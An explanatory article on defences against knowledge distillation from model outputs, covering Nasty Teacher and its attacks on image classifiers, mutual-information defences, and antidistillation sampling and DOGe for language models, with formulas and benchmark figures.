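# Defences against knowledge distillation from model outputs, and how robust they are

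## What is distillation from a model's outputs, and why do some providers want to stop it?

Distillation is the training of one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. With language models, those outputs are mostly text. A developer sends the teacher many prompts and trains the student to produce similar replies. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run, and it can gain a good part of the teacher's skill for much less than that skill cost to develop. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) trace the idea back at least to a 1992 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber.

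Most distillation is uncontroversial. AI companies use it to make smaller versions of their own large models, and OpenAI sells it as a service. Providers object when outsiders distil their models without permission, using models that customers can reach only through an API (a programming interface that takes prompts and returns text). Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate judiciary committee, described the technique as simply prompting a model for outputs that can be used to train another model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic judged that Chinese firms had breached their terms of service by doing this to build competing models.

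Distillation is hard for a provider to prevent because a student model trains on the same text that customers pay for. Some researchers have proposed changing that text so that it stays useful to readers but is less useful for training a student, an approach they call antidistillation. Whether this can work depends on how the provider's model selects words and how the student learns from them.

### How a student learns from text

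A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. If three candidate tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The top token's probability rises to about 0.87 at temperature 0.5 and falls to about 0.51 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, that probability approaches 1, so the model almost always picks the top token. The software draws one token at random according to the tokens' probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation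 for the next token.

A company that distils its own model can use all these numbers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an association of AI developers, notes that authorised distillation may draw on the teacher's probabilities or its internal activations, while an outsider often has only the finished output. The outsider therefore treats the teacher's replies as model answers and has the student imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning. For a collection $D$ of prompts $x$ and replies $y$, training adjusts the student's weights $\theta_S$ to reduce the negative log-likelihood of the teacher's text:

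$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_S) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\, \theta_S)$$

The loss is the sum, over every token in the teacher's replies, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave that token. A token that the student gave a probability of 0.25 adds 1.39 to the loss, while one it gave 0.5 adds 0.69. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

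This loss has a close connection with the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

KL divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and positive otherwise, and it depends on their order. If $P$ gives two tokens 0.5 each and $Q$ gives them 0.9 and 0.1, then $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)$ is about 0.51 and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|P)$ is about 0.37. The student's average negative log-likelihood on text drawn from the teacher equals the randomness in the teacher's choices, which the student cannot affect, plus the KL divergence between teacher and student. So fine-tuning pulls the student towards whatever distribution produced the text, even if the provider has altered it. The provider can also use KL divergence to measure how far its altered outputs have strayed from its normal ones.

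Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model without example texts. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more probable. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that developers often run RL after supervised fine-tuning because a fine-tuned model can already solve more of the problems, and so has better successes to learn from.

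### Why a reasoning trace teaches more than an answer

Recent models write out their working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Savani and colleagues illustrate this in their conference slides with a problem about a rectangular garden of 72 square metres whose length is 3 metres more than twice its width. A student model trained on the bare answer can lower its loss by memorising two numbers, which give no hint of the method. The trace sets the width to $w$, writes $w(2w+3)=72$, rearranges this into a quadratic equation and solves it. Each step is small enough for a modest model to learn to predict, and the same steps recur in thousands of other problems.

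The trace on the slide contains an error. It gives the square root of 585 as 24.04 instead of about 24.19, and so gets a width of 5.26 metres instead of 5.30. The loss measures only agreement with the teacher's text, so a student fine-tuned on this trace would learn the error along with the method. Several kinds of antidistillation depend on this effect.

How useful traces are varies with the set-up. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) cites a project called O1 Journey, in which a base model fine-tuned on only tens of thousands of traces outperformed OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The quality of the traces also matters. NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard* describes a public competition to improve one open model's reasoning. Many top teams trained on step-by-step traces, and those with the strongest approaches checked whether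 the traces worked and repaired the ones that did not.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, says reasoning traces are attractive to outsiders partly because they can contain information that the final answer leaves out. OpenAI trained copies of one student model either on a teacher's exact traces or on what users normally see, which includes only summaries of the reasoning. After supervised fine-tuning, the students trained on exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reported. After further training, they did better only with the most computing power tested, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, and the other students did better with less.

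### The student is a stranger

Text that is hard for one student model to learn from may be easy for another, and a provider seldom knows which student will be trained on its outputs. The provider sees the prompts sent to its API, but not the student's size, architecture or other training data. Savani and colleagues therefore design their defence against a proxy student, a small model that stands in for the unknown one, and then test whether it also harms a student from a different model family.

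The training method is just as uncertain. The loss above describes the simplest case, in which the student imitates every reply it gets. A distiller may instead ask the teacher to grade the student's attempts, clean a dataset, or invent new problems for reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, gives a more complicated example in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. A developer uses a GPT model to produce data for a small tool that converts PDFs into clean text, runs the tool over many documents, and trains a new model on the result. Lambert asks whether that last model counts as distilled from GPT. The answer is not obvious, and it is hard to see how a defence designed to harm a student that copies reasoning traces would affect this pipeline at all.

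Published experiments simplify much of this. Many of them measure success on two sets of mathematics problems. GSM8K consists of about 8,500 school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic, and MATH has 12,500 harder problems from secondary-school competitions. A program can check the final answers in both, which makes scoring easy. In their main experiments, Savani and colleagues used a teacher with 7 billion parameters (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, itself a product of distillation) and a student with 3 billion, both much smaller than a commercial frontier model. They compared each trained student with an undistilled baseline, the student's score before any training on the teacher's outputs. Because the untrained student did very badly, they showed it worked examples of the correct format before measuring that baseline. Results of this kind are good evidence about small models and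 school mathematics, but much weaker evidence about a large developer copying a frontier model's ability to write software.

### Why providers want to stop it

The most obvious reason providers want to stop distillation is money. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says competitors can use it to acquire capabilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of developing them. Google made the same point in a February 2026 report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, and called the practice a form of intellectual property theft. Copying is cheaper because a developer who trains a good reasoning model by reinforcement learning pays for many failed attempts, while someone who copies the finished traces pays only for the successful ones.

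The companies put at least as much weight on safety. Their models refuse some requests, and separate filters block others. A student trained on ordinary coding or biology answers may acquire the skill without the refusals, because its training data contain few of them and the filters remain on the provider's servers. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) cites two studies which found that distilled models often lose their teacher's safety training. OpenAI is particularly worried about cybersecurity, where skills learned from harmless defensive work may also help an attacker. Kolter (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, a talk on the method he helped to develop, adds that he would like closed models to stay ahead of open ones for a while, so that people have time to understand what the new capabilities are.

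The safety argument is weaker as an argument against unauthorised distillation in particular, because a model that a company distils from its own flagship could lose the same safeguards, and any developer, authorised or not, can add new ones. With unauthorised distillation, however, the provider can't control whether the developer adds them. That matters a good deal more if the developer is careless or hostile than if it is a university laboratory.

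### The case on the other side

Lambert's main objection is to the phrase "distillation attack". He accepts that some Chinese laboratories have broken into or tricked APIs to get reasoning that the provider meant to keep private, and he wants that stopped, but he would call it jailbreaking or abuse. Distillation itself is standard practice, and by his account the Olmo models draw on a mix of open and closed models, while Nvidia's latest Nemotron models derive in large part from Chinese open-weight ones. Closed models' terms of service generally forbid using them to build competitors, but providers have mostly not enforced this. Lambert fears that policy aimed at a few abusers will mainly harm academics and small companies.

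Some company heads openly admit to distilling competitors' models or defend the practice. When a lawyer for OpenAI asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk replied that AI companies generally distil one another and, when pressed, answered "Partly." Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has defended distillation as a principle of the open-source ecosystem, in a post that The Indian Express quoted in August 2026. The companies that object also face a charge of hypocrisy. Computer Weekly points out that they have themselves been sued for training on other people's work without consent, and that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay 1.5 billion dollars to settle one such lawsuit over pirated books. These lawsuits make it harder for the companies to rest their case on ownership alone, though they don't make unauthorised distillation harmless.

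Many providers now hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) objects that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them to follow what an automated process is doing. He grants that traces are not fully reliable, but argues that they are often the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions, and that without them a bad process runs longer before anyone notices.

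Savani and colleagues turn this complaint into an argument for antidistillation. They argue that the threat of distillation drives providers to hide token probabilities, summarise traces and restrict what users may do, so a defence that worked would remove much of the reason for hiding and let providers show more. This argument depends on users still being able to read and rely on the altered trace. If the changes that spoil a trace for a student also spoil it for someone checking an agent's work, the user is hardly better off than with a summary. In 2025, Kolter called the method interesting but not yet practical, partly because it reduced the teacher's accuracy too much.

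### Where a provider can intervene

A provider can defend against distillation at the account level, before its model answers a prompt. Anthropic looks for patterns across its traffic, because a prompt that seems innocent on its own looks suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. It has attributed campaigns on this scale to three Chinese companies. Providers can also make identity checks stricter.

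A provider can also check a finished model for traces of its text. A watermark is a hidden statistical bias in the teacher's choice of words, such as a slight preference for tokens on a secret "green" list that changes with the context. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues shape such a bias so that a student picks it up in training and the owner can later test a suspect model for it. Such detection can support a complaint or a lawsuit, but it does not prevent distillation, because the student has already learned from the outputs by the time it can be tested.

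The output itself, the main concern here, lies between the two. A provider can still act at this point after it has decided to answer, perhaps because it cannot tell the distiller from an honest customer. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) sorts the available defences into output perturbation, which disturbs the text; data poisoning, which plants material in the text that harms a student model; and information throttling, which gives less away.

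## What happened when such defences were tried on image classifiers?

Researchers perturbed the outputs of image classifiers to hinder copying several years before they tried it on language models. A classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each class in a fixed list, such as the ten digits, and its answer is the class with the highest probability. Because this output is small, it is easier than with a language model to see what a student learns from each part of it and what a defence removes.

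### Soft labels

A classifier trained without a teacher learns from hard labels, which give only the correct class of each picture. A teacher network can instead supply soft labels, which give its probabilities for every class. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) argued in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* that the probabilities of the wrong classes are informative because they show how the teacher generalises. For example, a good network will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to mistake it for a carrot.

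Hinton and colleagues gave an example with handwritten digits. For one picture of a 2, a teacher may give a 3 a probability of $10^{-6}$ and a 7 a probability of $10^{-9}$, while for another 2 these are swapped. Both pictures have the same hard label, but the soft labels show which 2 looks like a 3 and which looks like a 7. Probabilities this small barely affect the student's loss, so they raised the temperature. If 2, 3 and 7 were the only classes, the first picture's probabilities at temperature 10 would be about 0.73, 0.18 and 0.09, which are large enough for the student to learn from.

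On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large teacher network made 67 test errors, and a smaller student network trained on hard labels made 146. When the student was also trained to match the teacher's soft labels at temperature 20, it made 74. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training pictures. After they corrected its bias against the missing class, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

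### The Nasty Teacher of 2021

Many customers of a classifier need only the top class, so a provider could scramble the other probabilities without inconveniencing them much. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, trained a network to do this and called it a Nasty Teacher. They first trained a normal network $A$ and froze it. They then trained a second network $T$, usually of the same design, to minimise

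$$\sum_{(x,y)} \Big[ \mathrm{CE}\big(p_T(x),\, y\big) \;-\; \omega\,\tau^2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T^{\tau}(x)\,\|\,p_A^{\tau}(x)\big) \Big]$$

Here $p^{\tau}(x)$ is a network's list of probabilities for picture $x$ at temperature $\tau$. The first term is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class $y$, which keeps the network's answers right. The second term has a minus sign, so training pushes the network's probabilities away from those of the normal network. The weight $\omega$ balances the two terms, and the researchers kept it small, between 0.004 and 0.01 in their main experiments. Because the first term keeps the correct class's probability high, most of the change is in the probabilities of the wrong classes. The resulting soft labels often had several peaks. For example, a picture might score highly as both a bird and a dog, and a student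 that matched these scores would learn a false resemblance.

The students' loss put 90% of its weight on the teacher's soft labels and 10% on the true labels. One set of tests used CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in 100 classes, with a ResNet-50 network as the teacher. The defence lowered the teacher's accuracy only from 78.12% to 77.14%. MobileNetV2, a small student network, scored 69.12% with no teacher, 72.81% with a normal teacher and 3.36% with the nasty one. ShuffleNetV2, another small network, scored 71.17% with no teacher, 74.00% with the normal one and 63.16% with the nasty one. Across the main experiments on three datasets, the defence lowered the teacher's accuracy by between 0.02 and 2.60 percentage points, and every student did worse with the nasty teacher than with no teacher.

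Ma and colleagues also varied the student's temperature from 1 to 20, its weight on the soft labels and its share of the training pictures. The defence harmed the student each time. It also worked against a distillation method that generates its own pictures instead of using the originals, reducing the student's accuracy on the ten-class set CIFAR-10 from 92.49% to 86.15%.

A distiller whose student scored only 3.36% would soon notice the problem, and anyone with the labelled pictures could train a model without the teacher and get 69.12%. The provider therefore needs to prevent distilled students from beating that undistilled baseline. Most of these tests changed only the settings of one training method, so a different method might still beat it.

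### The replies of 2021 and 2022

The first reply came later in 2021, in *Analyzing the Confidentiality of Undistillable Teachers in Knowledge Distillation* by Kundu, Sun and colleagues. They first tried distilling a second student from the original student, but the second did even worse, so the harm passed from one model to the next. They then built a "skeptical student", which has a small extra classifier attached partway through the network. The teacher's soft labels train only the layers up to that point, and the final output learns from the true labels. The student's final output also helps to train its own earlier layers.

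With a nasty ResNet-18 as the teacher on CIFAR-100, this method raised MobileNetV2's accuracy from 7.13% to 66.62%, still below the 69.24% it reached without a teacher. On some other pairings the skeptical student did beat its baseline, but some of that gain could have come from the part of the method in which the student teaches itself. The method mostly let students avoid harm from the teacher rather than learn what the provider wanted to protect.

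Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling the Undistillable*, went further by repairing the soft labels. Their first method, High-Temperature Composition (HTC), raises the temperature enough to shrink the false peaks. Suppose a Nasty Teacher gives four classes the logits 10, 9.5, 2 and 0, and the first class is correct. At temperature 4 the probabilities are about 0.48, 0.42, 0.06 and 0.04, so the second class is a false peak, almost as high as the correct class. At temperature 50 they are about 0.27, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.22. HTC then mixes these probabilities with the true label. An equal mixture gives about 0.64, 0.14, 0.12 and 0.11, so the correct class stands out again and the second class is only slightly higher than the other two.

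The second method, Sequence of Contrastive Models (SCM), reuses the technique that produced the Nasty Teacher. The attacker trains a new network to be accurate but to differ from the Nasty Teacher, then another to differ from that one, and so on, and averages their outputs with the teacher's. Each network has its own false peaks, while real resemblances between classes tend to recur, so averaging should shrink the false ones. On CIFAR-100, the average was much closer to a normal ResNet-18 than the Nasty Teacher was, with a KL divergence of 5.84 instead of 14.64.

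Their results on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50 teacher were as follows (accuracy in %):

| Student | No teacher | Normal teacher | Nasty Teacher | HTC | SCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CNN | 58.38 | 61.84 | 58.93 | 61.24 | 59.58 |
| MobileNetV2 | 68.90 | 72.22 | 3.03 | 70.49 | 71.66 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 71.43 | 73.91 | 62.80 | 72.37 | 73.25 |

Jandial and colleagues report that their methods improve learning from a Nasty Teacher by up to 68.63%. This figure is the percentage-point rise in MobileNetV2's accuracy, from 3.03% to 71.66%, and most of it only undoes the damage caused by the Nasty Teacher. The student gained 2.76 points over having no teacher. A normal teacher would have added 3.32 points, so SCM recovered about five sixths of the benefit that the defence was meant to block.

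Even this may overstate how much came from the protected model. SCM trains additional full-size networks on the true labels, and a student could learn something from those networks without the Nasty Teacher. HTC depends less on the attacker's data. Without true labels, it raised ShuffleNetV2's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 64.41% to 74.17%. It also helped students that had none of the original images, though some of those still scored poorly.

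As a better defence, the same researchers proposed releasing one of the intermediate networks from SCM, which have more false peaks than the original Nasty Teacher. On CIFAR-100, this cut the ShuffleNetV2 student's accuracy to 54.00%, against 63.16% with the original defence, and lowered the teacher's own accuracy from 77.40% to 75.44%. To check that the teacher's lower accuracy had not caused the student's drop, they stopped training an ordinary Nasty Teacher early, at 76.2% accuracy, and its student still scored 62.95%. They did not report how the new defence performed against HTC or SCM, the two attacks that had prompted it.

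### What would count as undistillable?

A provider could instead release fewer probabilities. Jandial and colleagues objected that many applications need the full list, but in 2022 Ma, Huang and colleagues, some of whom had helped invent the Nasty Teacher, proposed a compromise. In *Sparse Logits Suffice to Fail Knowledge Distillation*, the teacher supplies only a sparse set of its logits. By then there were several defences and attacks, but no agreed test of whether they worked.

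Yang and Ye (2024), in *Markov Knowledge Distillation*, define a network as resistant to a particular distillation method if that method fails on it, and as distillable if any method succeeds. A method succeeds if the student outperforms the same student trained alone with label smoothing, a common technique that takes a little of the target probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all classes. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the correct class gets 0.91 and each other class gets 0.01. The comparison is fair because soft labels at a very high temperature become almost uniform, so a student trained on them and the true labels gets little more than label smoothing. By this standard, Yang and Ye found that Nasty Teachers resisted the earlier methods but were fully distillable by their new one.

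A network is therefore undistillable only if no method works on it. In 2025 the same two researchers and a colleague tried to build one. Ye, Mohajer Hamidi and Yang (2025), in *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*, reasoned that soft labels help because they differ between pictures of the same class, as with the two kinds of 2. If every 2 got the same soft label, the student would learn little beyond the class. They measured the differences with conditional mutual information, which for a class $y$ is

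$$I(X;\hat{Y}\mid Y=y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_X\,\|\,s_y)\;\big|\;Y=y\,\big]$$

Here $X$ is a picture, $\hat{Y}$ is the class the network predicts, $q_X$ is its soft label for the picture, and $s_y$ is the average soft label of the class. Suppose a network gives the classes 2, 3 and 7 the probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 for one picture of a 2, and 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09 for another. The average soft label is 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the measure is about 0.037. If the network gave both pictures the average soft label, the measure would be zero and the network would be just as accurate.

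A distiller can magnify small differences by changing the temperature, even with access only to the probabilities, not the logits. Ye and colleagues therefore trained their network to be accurate while keeping the measure low, for each class, at the temperature that made it highest. The defence did not reduce the network's accuracy. On ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs, a ResNet-34's accuracy rose slightly, from 73.31% to 73.69%.

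They tested the defence with seven distillation methods, including HTC and their own Markov method, on eight pairs of teacher and student. Every distilled student did worse than its label-smoothed counterpart. Each of the seven rival defences they tested, including the Nasty Teacher and the sparse one, let at least one distilled student beat its label-smoothed counterpart. Against the Nasty Teacher, HTC succeeded in one of six pairings and Markov distillation in all six.

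However, the best distilled student in each pairing fell short by only 0.03 to 0.25 percentage points, which is similar to the variation between training runs. Ye and colleagues repeated one close comparison with five random seeds, and the label-smoothed student won every time. But they tried thirteen strengths of label smoothing and chose one that beat all the distilled students. On the two smaller datasets, they ran most of the distillation methods only at a temperature of 4, and ran HTC at 20, although its inventors had relied on temperatures of about 50 or more. Tuning the distillation settings as carefully might well close a gap of a tenth of a point.

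They did not test SCM or the skeptical student, and they acknowledge having no proof that the network is undistillable. No attack on the method appears to have been published since. That is weak evidence of its strength, because the Nasty Teacher also looked secure until someone designed an attack for it.

### From pictures to text

The Nasty Teacher withstood many settings of one training method, but within about a year and a half other researchers had found ways to benefit from training on its outputs. This is a warning for anyone defending text outputs, because someone distilling from text has at least as much freedom to change the method. The choice of baseline matters for text too, since a student that ends up worse than it began shows only that its developer should have discarded the data.

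The attacks themselves carry over less well to language models, because HTC needs the full list of probabilities and their interfaces mostly return only sampled text. A token with a probability of $10^{-6}$ turns up about once in a million draws, so a distiller can't realistically recover such small probabilities by sampling repeatedly. In *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the same information measure to a language model's logits and note that logits carry much more information than the sampled text.

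Replacing a classifier's soft labels with hard ones removes most of what the teacher adds, at least if the distiller already has labelled pictures. A language model's text is already a sequence of hard labels, one per token, but students still learn a great deal from it because the distiller usually has no reasoning traces of similar quality. The Nasty Teacher could also put its false signals in probabilities that most customers never look at, whereas false signals in a reasoning trace would be visible to customers too.

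## How can a teacher choose its words so that a student learns less from them?

A provider can change a model's token probabilities before sampling each token. This changes which words the model produces, so it affects even a distiller who sees only the finished text. In antidistillation sampling (ADS), the provider raises the probability of tokens that would harm a student trained on them and lowers the probability of tokens that would help. The hard part is identifying these tokens quickly enough to repeat the calculation each time the model generates a token.

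### Scoring a token by the harm it would do

Savani and colleagues start with a proxy student, whose weights $\theta_P$ the provider controls, and a downstream loss $\ell(\theta_P)$, which is high when the proxy is bad at the skill the provider wants to protect. In their experiments, this loss was the proxy's negative log-likelihood on traces the teacher had written normally for held-out problems. A provider could use another measure, as long as it varies smoothly with the weights.

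Suppose the teacher has written the tokens $x_{1:t}$ and is about to draw the next one. For a candidate token $v$, imagine that a distiller trains the proxy on that token alone. One training step of size $\eta$ moves the proxy's weights to

$$\theta_P^{+} = \theta_P + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_P} \log p(v \mid x_{1:t};\, \theta_P)$$

The gradient, written $\nabla$, is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises a quantity fastest, so this step makes $v$ more probable. The harm that the token does is the resulting change in the downstream loss:

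$$\Delta(v) = \ell(\theta_P^{+}) - \ell(\theta_P)$$

If $\Delta(v)$ is positive, training on $v$ makes the proxy worse at the task. Computing $\Delta(v)$ directly would be too slow while generating a response for a customer. A vocabulary often has more than 100,000 tokens, and the provider would have to update the proxy and measure its loss on the whole held-out set for each token at every position.

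Some calculus removes most of the work. When the step is very small, the change in loss is proportional to the step size, and dividing by $\eta$ leaves an inner product of two gradients:

$$\lim_{\eta \to 0} \frac{\Delta(v)}{\eta} = \big\langle \nabla \ell(\theta_P),\; \nabla_{\theta_P} \log p(v \mid x_{1:t};\, \theta_P) \big\rangle$$

An inner product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. Here it is positive if changing the weights to make $v$ more probable also tends to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss is the same for every token, so the provider can compute it once and store it, but the gradient for making a token more probable differs for each candidate.

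The inner product is symmetrical, however. It gives the rate at which the loss changes when the weights move to favour $v$, and it equally gives the rate at which the log-probability of $v$ changes when the weights move to raise the loss. The second rate is far cheaper to estimate, because a single run of a model gives the probabilities of all tokens at once. The provider makes two copies of the proxy, shifts one a small distance $\epsilon$ along the gradient of the loss and the other the same distance against it, and compares their predictions:

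$$\hat{\Delta}(v) = \frac{\log p\big(v \mid x_{1:t};\, \theta_P + \epsilon \nabla \ell(\theta_P)\big) - \log p\big(v \mid x_{1:t};\, \theta_P - \epsilon \nabla \ell(\theta_P)\big)}{2\epsilon}$$

This is a finite difference, an estimate of a rate of change from two nearby points. One copy is now slightly worse at the task than the other, and a token's score is positive if the worse copy gives it the higher probability. Scoring the entire vocabulary takes two forward passes, which are runs of the proxy without any training.

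If $\epsilon$ is very small, the shift disappears in rounding because the models store their weights at low precision, while a large $\epsilon$ makes the estimate inaccurate. A value of 0.01 worked well. Savani and colleagues also computed the inner product exactly, which gave similar protection but made sampling about eight times slower.

### The sampling rule

The teacher then draws its next token from the adjusted distribution

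$$\tilde{p}(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p(v \mid x_{1:t};\, \theta_T) + \lambda\,\hat{\Delta}(v)\Big)$$

Here $\theta_T$ stands for the teacher's weights, $\tau$ is the temperature, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Savani and colleagues call $\hat{\Delta}$ a penalty, although a positive value makes a token more likely to be selected.

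With three candidate tokens and a temperature of 1, the rule works like this:

| Token | Teacher's probability | Penalty | Adjusted, strength 0.2 | Adjusted, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | −1 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.10 | +1 | 0.13 | 0.34 |

At strength 1, the rule multiplies A's probability by $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, which gives 0.22. It leaves B at 0.30 and multiplies C's by $e$, about 2.72, which gives 0.27. Dividing each by their sum, 0.79, gives the last column. A, which was the teacher's most likely token, is now the least likely of the three. At strength 0.2, the order stays the same and the teacher's output changes little.

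The rule applies to the whole vocabulary, including tokens the teacher would almost never choose. A token with a probability of 0.0001 and a $\lambda\hat{\Delta}$ of 8 ends up with about the same weight as an unpenalised token with a probability of 0.3. Only the low starting probability of nonsense tokens keeps them out of the text, and a large enough penalty overrides it.

### The original experiments

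The teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the proxy was Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model from the Qwen family on which the teacher is based. The student, Llama-3.2-3B, came from a different family. Savani and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss on 30% of the training problems and trained the student on the teacher's traces for the rest. They tested on GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects.

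Almost anything that degrades the teacher's text will also make the student worse, so it is useful to compare a defence with a cruder way of degrading the text. Here the cruder method was raising the teacher's sampling temperature, and the students were compared at settings where both methods reduced the teacher's own performance equally.

On MMLU, the unaltered teacher scored 72% and its student up to 52%. Raising the temperature until the teacher lost 4 points left the student at about 52%, while ADS brought the student as low as 40% for the same loss in the teacher. On GSM8K, ADS lowered the teacher from 90% to 89% and the student from 65% to 56%. Raising the temperature enough to cause a similar loss in the teacher did not lower the student's score.

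Driving the student below its undistilled baseline required the teacher to lose much more accuracy. On GSM8K the teacher's accuracy had to fall to about 70% with ADS, and to about 20% with temperature alone. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes the same trade-off as a loss of roughly 20% for the teacher against roughly 40% for the student. ADS is clearly better than temperature alone, but few customers would accept a model that scores 70% on school arithmetic when a rival's scores 90%.

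Savani and colleagues also tested whether the penalties carry real information by shuffling them among the tokens and flipping their signs at random, which preserves the size of the disturbance but not its direction. The real penalties gave a better trade-off. During training, the student's loss fell on the altered traces but rose on held-out normal traces, so the student was learning the altered text while getting worse at the task. Results were broadly similar when teacher, proxy and student all came from the Qwen family or all from the Llama family.

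ADS did less well in a later reproduction, *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which used the same teacher, proxy and student to compare it with a new method. On MMLU, with the teacher at 68%, the student still reached 49.4%, compared with 40% in the original experiment. On GSM8K, with the teacher at about 89%, the student averaged 60.5% under ADS and 57.5% under ordinary sampling, so the defence did nothing useful at that mild strength. The reproduction used a sampling temperature of 0.9 or more instead of 0.6, and three passes over the training data instead of four. Researchers also have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own. Still, the 2025 results evidently depend on details that the distiller partly controls.

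### What the altered traces look like

Savani and colleagues printed some of the altered traces. In one, from a setting where the teacher scored 82%, the reasoning about a girl saving for a wallet is sound until the end, where the text calls her "Stingy Betty" and then repeats the sentence with the word "beverage" in front. At 71%, a trace about a painter's sales opens by repeating the word "fiber" and stating that the model's main role is to provide XML-RPC requests (a way for programs to call one another), but then solves the problem correctly. At 28%, a trace about beetles digresses into rodents, alcohol and strings of Chinese characters, and still ends with the right answer. That last example is weak evidence about ADS in particular, because a high temperature that reduced the teacher's accuracy as much also produced gibberish.

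*Hiding in Plain Sight*, a paper by other researchers, reports that ADS traces contain about 600 repeated tokens on average and that about 59% of a trace carries no meaning. The damage depends heavily on the strength of the defence. On MATH, a language model acting as judge gave the teacher's normal traces an average of 4.62 for coherence, fluency and completeness. It gave 4.44 when ADS lowered the teacher's accuracy by about one point, and 3.57 when ADS lowered it by about eleven.

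Dao and colleagues call the worst cases "anti-distillation hacking", where the final answer stays correct but the reasoning before it becomes incoherent. Such a reply passes a benchmark that checks only final answers, but it would not satisfy a customer who wants to follow the reasoning. Visible damage also helps the distiller, who can discard the bad traces. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, asking the teacher again and filtering out repetition improved the student's results against ADS.

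### Training the change into the teacher

ADS also slows the teacher down because it runs a proxy model twice for each token. If the proxy is about half the teacher's size, this roughly doubles the computation. A provider can avoid these extra runs by training the teacher in advance to write text that students learn less from.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, short for Defensive Output Generation, retrain only the teacher's output layer. This is the last step of the computation, which turns the model's internal state into a logit for every token. They freeze everything else and train the layer to minimise, in effect,

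$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} \;-\; \lambda \sum_t m_t\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T^{\alpha}(\cdot \mid x_{1:t}) \,\|\, p_P^{\alpha}(\cdot \mid x_{1:t})\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the teacher's own normal replies, which keeps the teacher competent. The second rewards the teacher for differing from the predictions of a proxy student, with both distributions softened at a temperature $\alpha$ of 2. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens in the reasoning and 0 for tokens in the final answer, so only the reasoning changes. The design resembles the 2021 Nasty Teacher, except that it pushes the teacher away from a small student instead of a normal copy of itself.

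Unlike the penalty in ADS, this objective does not measure harm to a task. Li and colleagues assume that if small models assign low probability to a piece of reasoning, they will also find it hard to learn from. That is not obviously right, since a student has the most to learn from correct steps that it would not have predicted.

Training took only 100 steps. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher and GSM8K as the training data, accuracy changed as follows (in percentage points; ARC-Challenge contains school science questions and CommonsenseQA everyday ones):

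| Test | Teacher | Llama-3.2-1B student | Gemma-3-1B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +1.5 | −12.9 | −22.7 |
| MATH | +0.8 | −20.8 | −20.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | −2.4 | −18.9 | −31.7 |
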